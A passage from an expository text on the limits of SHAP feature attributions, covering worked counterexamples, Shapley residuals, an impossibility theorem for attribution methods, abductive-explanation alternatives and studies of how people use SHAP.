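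So a high score does not prove that a feature is needed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that, for interventional SHAP, a score near zero does not prove that a feature is unnecessary either. They found their counterexamples by computer, using the fact that SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. In one, the data lie on a ring and the model depends on both coordinates, yet the SHAP value of the first coordinate is zero at every point of the ring.

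A case with only four data points works in the same way and is easy to check. Let the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) be equally common, and let the model be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1\,(1 - 4x_2^2).$$

At all four points the output is simply $x_1$. For the input (1, 0) the calculation is as follows.

| Known features | Inputs to average | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | the four data points | 0 |
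| $x_1 = 1$ | (1, 0) half the time, (1, 1) or (1, −1) otherwise | −1 |
| $x_2 = 0$ | (1, 0), (−1, 0), and (0, 0) twice | 0 |
| both | (1, 0) | 1 |

The first feature lowers the output by 1 if it comes first and raises it by 1 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. The second feature's SHAP value is 1. By symmetry, the first feature also gets 0 at (−1, 0), and at the other two points both features get 0. The first feature's mean absolute SHAP value is therefore exactly zero, although it determines every prediction on real data. If it were dropped, $x_2$ alone would not be enough to distinguish an output of 1 from an output of −1.

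The cause is the spliced inputs that interventional values require. At (1, 1), which never occurs in the data, the model outputs −3, and this cancels the feature's real effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' remedy is to include such inputs among the cases to be explained:

1. Shuffle each column of the data separately, so that every combination of observed values can occur.
2. Calculate SHAP values for the shuffled rows, with the shuffled data as the background.
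3. Average their absolute values.

In the four-point example, the first feature's score rises from 0 to 0.5, matching the second feature's score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every possible combination of observed values, the model's output on those combinations does not depend on that feature. The real data are among those combinations, so the feature is then safe to drop.

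There is also a proven bound for scores that are small but not zero. If the model has $d$ features, its outputs lie between 0 and 1, and a feature's score on the shuffled distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by a mean squared error of less than $d^2\varepsilon$. A similar bound holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even if its estimates are not close to the true SHAP values.

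The bound is loose. Always predicting 1/2 keeps the squared error at or below 1/4, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is less than $1/(4d^2)$, which is 0.0025 with 10 features and 0.000025 with 100. The error is also an average over shuffled rows. If few of those rows are realistic, the error on real data could be much larger.

The remedy can also keep unnecessary features. With the copied coin flips, $x_2$ has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1 in the model $3x_1 - 2x_2$, whether or not the data are shuffled, although $x_1$ alone would reproduce every real prediction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features, since better methods exist. Their advice is for people who already use it that way, and it changes only the data they give the software.

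## What a SHAP value does and does not tell about a model

A low global score does not prove that a feature is unnecessary to the model, and an exact SHAP value for a single prediction is just as easy to misread. People who ask for an explanation usually want to know whether the output would change if a feature changed, whether the decision depended on that feature, or which feature they should alter to get a better result. These questions generally can't be answered directly from a SHAP value, because it averages a feature's marginal contributions over all orderings of the features.

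In Model A, for example, fever has a SHAP value of 30 for the patient with both symptoms, but the score would fall by 80 without the fever. In a linear model with independent features, however, replacing a feature with its average lowers the output by exactly the feature's SHAP value.

### Equal shares of a product

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show how far a model that multiplies its features can depart from this case. Let $f(x) = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$, where the features are independent and each averages 0. The expected product of independent features is the product of their expectations, so if even one feature is absent, the expected output is 0. Only the last feature to arrive adds anything, and each feature comes last in one order out of $d$. Therefore

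$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x)}{d},$$

whatever the feature's own value is. For the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

| Change to the input (10, 0.1) | New output |
|---|---|
| replace $x_1$ with its average, 0 | 0 |
| replace $x_2$ with its average, 0 | 0 |
| raise $x_1$ by 1 | 1.1 |
| raise $x_2$ by 1 | 11 |

The equal split makes sense as a measure of what happens when a feature returns to its average, since replacing either feature with its average removes the whole output. But it does not show that the output is a hundred times as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$.

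Kumar and colleagues compare this with a crude rule for linear models, which gives nothing to features with no effect and divides the total equally among the rest. The rule satisfies symmetry and null effects but not additivity. They argue that Shapley values are as uninformative for products as this rule is for linear models. This holds in their example only because both features average exactly 0. If both averaged 1 instead, the attributions for (10, 0.1) would be 4.95 and −4.95, which separate the high value from the low one. The zero-average case still matters because analysts often standardise features to a mean of 0 before training.

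### Explaining by contrast

People tend to explain an event by comparing it with something else that could have happened, according to social science research that Kumar and colleagues review. We can read a set of SHAP values as such a comparison, between the prediction and the average output, but there may be no case with that output. In Model A the average is 20, although every patient scores either 0 or 80.

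Each marginal contribution is also a different comparison, and the SHAP value averages them all. Kumar and colleagues doubt that the average is a sensible summary, because people find some comparisons more meaningful than others. In an example they take from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature as the cause, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues think that dividing the credit among all three causes fundamentally conflicts with this preference.

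The conflict is smaller than they suggest. If the comparison is with a beetle that has neither mutation and lives at a different temperature, the Shapley value gives 2/3 of the credit to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. This ranking matches people's preference, but a reader can't tell from the three numbers that the temperature was necessary and that either mutation would have been enough. If every beetle in the background data lived at that temperature, the temperature would get no credit.

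### Which feature should a person change?

Someone who has been refused a loan may take a large attribution as advice. Kumar and colleagues' counterexample has a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2 .$$

The average output is 0. A person with $x = 1$ scores 2, so the SHAP value of $x$ is 2. A score of 2 is the highest possible, so any change to $x$ would lower it. A large positive SHAP value for an above-average $x$ therefore doesn't mean that raising $x$ further would raise the score.

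Choosing a successful applicant as the baseline does not solve the problem. Suppose a bank approves only people who have both a steady income and savings, and an applicant has neither. Compared with an approved applicant, each shortcoming gets an attribution of −1/2. Yet fixing only one of them would not change the decision. The attribution averages a shortcoming's effect when the other is absent and its effect when the other is present, and only the second matters to this applicant, who has both.

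SHAP also doesn't distinguish features people can change, such as savings, from those they can't, such as age. Other methods search for a realistic change that would reverse the decision. Researchers call the results counterfactual explanations or, if they include only changes the person can make, actionable recourse.

### Measuring what the average loses

A SHAP value of 0.5 could be the average of 0.5 and 0.5 or of 10 and −9. To distinguish such cases, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, measure how much a feature's marginal contributions vary. They picture the coalitions as the corners of a cube, or a square if there are two features. Each edge represents one feature joining a coalition and carries the resulting marginal contribution. The residual of feature $i$ takes three steps to calculate:

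1. Keep the numbers on the edges where $i$ joins, and set the numbers on all other edges to zero.
2. Find the game $v_i$ whose own marginal contributions come closest to these numbers by least squares.
3. Subtract the marginal contributions of $v_i$ from the numbers in step 1.

The residual is $r_i = \nabla_i v - \nabla v_i$, where $\nabla$ turns a game into its list of marginal contributions and $\nabla_i$ keeps only those of feature $i$. The same calculation gives the SHAP value as $v_i(N) - v_i(\varnothing)$. The residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every coalition. With two features, the residual's length is half the difference between a feature's two marginal contributions, so each symptom in Model A has a residual of length 10.

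The models $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ and $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, with independent features that average 0, both output 3 for the input (1, 1, 1), and every SHAP value is 1. But raising $x_2$ by 1 adds 1 to the first output and 2 to the second. The residuals differ between the models. They are all zero in the first, but $x_2$ and $x_3$ have nonzero residuals in the second. Groups of features can also have residuals. In the second model, the pair of $x_2$ and $x_3$ has a residual of zero, which means that the two interact only with each other.

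A feature can have a SHAP value of 0 even when the model uses it to discriminate. Kumar and colleagues imagine a university that admits applicants when $g + d - 2dg$ is positive, where $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and $d$ is −1 or 1 depending on the department. A woman applying to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man applying there scores 2 and is admitted. If both features average 0, gender adds 1 to the woman's score when it is added first and subtracts 1 when it is added second. Its SHAP value is the average of these two contributions, which is 0, but its residual has a length of 1.

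The same cancellation occurred in a decision tree trained to predict office occupancy from the light level and the hour. For one combination of the two, the expected probabilities were as follows.

| Known features | Expected probability that the office is occupied |
|---|---|
| none | 0.24 |
| light level | 0.40 |
| hour | 0.25 |
| both | 0.01 |

The light level raises the probability by 0.16 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.24, from 0.25 to 0.01, if the hour is already known. Its SHAP value is the average of these two effects, which is only −0.04.

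With the conditional value function, correlations between features can also produce residuals. For the linear model $x_1 + 3x_2$ and the input (1, 1), where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\alpha$, the SHAP values are $1 + \alpha$ and $3 - \alpha$, and both residuals have length $2\alpha$. A large residual therefore indicates that the SHAP value does not describe a fixed effect, but the analyst cannot learn from it what to conclude instead. Kumar and colleagues calculate residuals from the values of all coalitions, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. They did not test whether residuals help people make better decisions.

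### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that, without further knowledge of the model, no way of reading SHAP values, however careful, can avoid the problem in these examples. They treat reading an explanation as a test in which a user looks at the attributions and chooses between two claims about the model, such as that the output rises when a feature increases slightly, or that it does not. The test's sensitivity is how often it recognises the first claim when that is true, and its specificity is how often it recognises the second when that is true. Random guessing gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

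The theorem covers any attribution method that is linear and complete (locally accurate), including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, no test based on such attributions can guarantee a total above 1 for every model in the class. Neural networks easily meet this richness condition.

A SHAP value compares the prediction with the model's outputs for other inputs, so changes far from the input can offset any behaviour close to it. The table gives the outputs of four models with a single feature, which is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The person whose prediction is being explained has a value of 3.

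| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | SHAP value at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising near 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| falling near 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| flat near 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| rising near 3, high at 0 and 1 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | −2 |

The first three models have the same SHAP value, so any rule for interpreting that value must lead to the same conclusion about all three. Reading 2 as a sign that the output is rising is correct for the first model and wrong for the second. The fourth model behaves exactly like the first near 3, but its SHAP value has the opposite sign. The argument extends to many features because a model can be a sum of one-feature functions, each with its own offsetting changes.

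Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to finding changes that would improve a person's outcome and to detecting spurious features, which a model should not rely on. Spurious features are hard to detect with SHAP values because, as in the flat model, a feature can have a SHAP value of 2 even if small changes to it don't affect the output.

The theorem limits what users can infer from SHAP's results, but SHAP still satisfies both completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey make a different claim when they describe the theorem as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

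The theorem is about the worst case, so SHAP may still do better than random guessing on typical models. If we know that a model is linear, for instance, a positive SHAP value for a feature whose value is above average means that the output rises with the feature. But this conclusion depends on knowing the kind of model as well as the attribution, and users seldom have comparable knowledge of a neural network or a large ensemble of trees.

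Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. They advise defining the task first, because evaluating the model repeatedly can then outperform many more complex attribution methods. In the table, running the model at 3 and 4 is enough to tell whether the output rises. To find out whether it usually rises for people similar to the applicant, an analyst could draw similar inputs at random, raise the feature in each and count how often the output rises. About 400 pairs of evaluations would estimate how often the output rises to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, however many features the model has. The analyst must still decide how much to change the feature and which other features to keep fixed.

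### Credit for features that are irrelevant to the decision

Other critics object that SHAP can rank features in the wrong order. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva made this argument in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which compares Shapley values with abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. No feature can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee.

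Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, illustrate the idea with a bank that approves a loan if the applicant meets any of three conditions:

- The applicant is over 20 and wants the loan for education.
- The applicant's credit score is above 700.
- The applicant has more than 50,000 in the bank.

An applicant who meets all three has three abductive explanations: age together with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. A feature is relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

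*Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses a small regression tree to show that SHAP can give credit to an irrelevant feature and none to a relevant one. The tree has two features, and its four possible inputs are equally likely.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and it stays 1 whatever $x_2$ is, as long as $x_1$ is 1. So $x_1$ alone is an abductive explanation. It is the only one, because the output can still change to 1.5 when only $x_2$ is fixed. Since the outputs are numbers, we have to decide how large a difference counts as a change, and any threshold below 0.5 gives this result.

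The value function is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only $x_1$ is known, 1.25 when only $x_2$ is known, and 1 when both are. The relevant feature, $x_1$, adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0. The irrelevant feature, $x_2$, adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25. The null effects property still holds, because $x_2$ contributes to the empty coalition.

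Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show that infinitely many models behave this way. Replacing the outputs −0.5 and 1.5 with $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$ gives the relevant feature a SHAP value of 0 and the irrelevant one a value of $\alpha$, which can be as large as we like. They prove that for any number of yes-or-no features from four up, there is a yes-or-no classifier in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. They also construct continuous models, including ones whose output cannot change abruptly, in which a relevant feature has a score of zero and an irrelevant one has a nonzero score.

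These proofs show that such failures are possible in many kinds of model, but not how often they occur in trained models. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the SHAP software makes the problem worse because it only approximates Shapley values. However, this approximation error is separate from the problem in the examples, where the values are exact.

### Replacing the value function

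Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function for these failures and keep the Shapley formula. Their proposal replaces the expected output with a yes-or-no question about each coalition:

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the same decision,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the regression tree, a coalition has value 1 if it contains $x_1$ and 0 if it does not. The attributions are therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this value function, a feature gets an attribution of zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

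Biradar and colleagues calculate scores from the list of abductive explanations, without using the Shapley value. One score is the number of explanations that contain a feature. Another, the responsibility index, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature. For the loan applicant, the scores compare as follows.

| Score | Credit score | Bank balance | Age | Purpose |
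|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of explanations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| responsibility index | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value with $v_a$ | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The Shapley values with $v_a$ distinguish most sharply between features that are sufficient alone and features that are sufficient only in combination with another. But they are never negative, and here they add up to 1, not to the gap between the prediction and the average output. They can't show whether a feature raised or lowered a risk score, or by how much.

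The new values can also be much harder to compute. For certain logical circuits, standard SHAP values take polynomial time, while the new values are NP-hard to compute, so researchers know of no efficient general algorithm and doubt that one exists. Létoffé and colleagues therefore suggest sSHAP, a version that is easier to compute. It replaces the model with a function that returns 1 if an input gets the same decision as $x$ and 0 otherwise, then runs the ordinary SHAP software on that function.

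They tested sSHAP on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of these inputs, and sSHAP did so for none. The trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, so 43 out of 112 is not an estimate of how common the problem is. sSHAP also does not guarantee a correct ranking, because if a model already outputs only 0 or 1 and outputs 1 for $x$, the replacement function is the same as the model and any failure remains.

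Scores based on guarantees may be harder to manipulate. Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave harmlessly on the spliced inputs that Kernel SHAP generates, which hides the discrimination from the attributions. An abductive explanation must hold for every possible input, so harmless behavior on only some inputs can't hide discrimination in this way. Biradar and colleagues report that their scores detected biases that SHAP and LIME missed.

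### How well SHAP withstands these criticisms

Shapley's axioms concern the fair division of an output among features and imply nothing about what would happen if a feature changed. The examples do not contradict the theorem, because every attribution in them is a correct Shapley value. But advising applicants and checking a model for discrimination both depend on what would happen if a feature changed, so the axioms do not justify using SHAP for either task. A bank can use SHAP values to tell an applicant how the gap between her score and the average divides among her features. It needs further evidence from the model to tell her that she should work on the feature with the largest negative attribution.

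One can also object that SHAP values are not meant to measure relevance in the logical sense. *Null importance* (2026) supports this view by showing that each value function leads to its own notion of relevance. For example, a feature can add nothing to a model's accuracy once all the others are available and still get a nonzero Shapley value, because it improves accuracy in smaller coalitions. In the regression tree, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output if $x_1$ is unknown, so giving $x_2$ some credit is reasonable for a method that averages over states of knowledge. The logical definition also has a weakness, because it counts a feature as relevant even if the feature could change the decision only in combinations of values that almost never occur.

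This objection is less convincing for the zero that $x_1$ receives. Changing $x_1$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 1.5, and learning its value changes the expected output in both orders. Its SHAP value is zero because two opposite effects cancel, as they did for gender in the admissions example. The zero therefore doesn't show that $x_1$ has no effect, even if one rejects the logical definition of relevance.

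Using $v_a$ as the value function solves the ranking problem. It also takes the method outside the scope of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because the new attributions are neither complete for the original output nor linear in the model. They show which features can guarantee a decision, but a person who wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help still has to run the model with that income.

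### Do SHAP values help people?

Kumar and colleagues (2020) review several studies of data scientists and other users that bear on whether these misreadings happen in practice. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed and surveyed data scientists using interpretability tools, including the SHAP software. Many participants did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents, yet used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Weerts and colleagues (2019) tested whether SHAP helped people judge if a model's predictions were correct, and found no evidence that it did.

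The second study tests usefulness more directly, because it measured performance on a task instead of understanding. It failed to find a benefit, but that doesn't establish that there is none, and SHAP might still help with other tasks, such as finding faults in the data.

Research on other explanation tools suggests why people might trust attributions too much. Passi and Jackson (2018) spent time with a corporate data science team whose managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuition. When some features did not match, a data scientist told them that models use complex mathematics and can find things people don't know. Since both expected and unexpected features could be explained in the model's favor, almost any list of features could have seemed to support it.

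Simpler explanations do not necessarily prevent mistakes either. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018), people who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following its advice when it was good, and were worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to process. The experiment did not involve SHAP, but it shows that how well people understand a model and how well they use it should be tested separately.

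Kumar and colleagues recommend starting from specific questions, such as whether a feature contains a processing error or whether the model relies on a spurious correlation. They accept that Shapley values can help start such an investigation but doubt that the values can settle it. Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP this way when a jump in one feature's plot led them to the hospital's misconfigured records.
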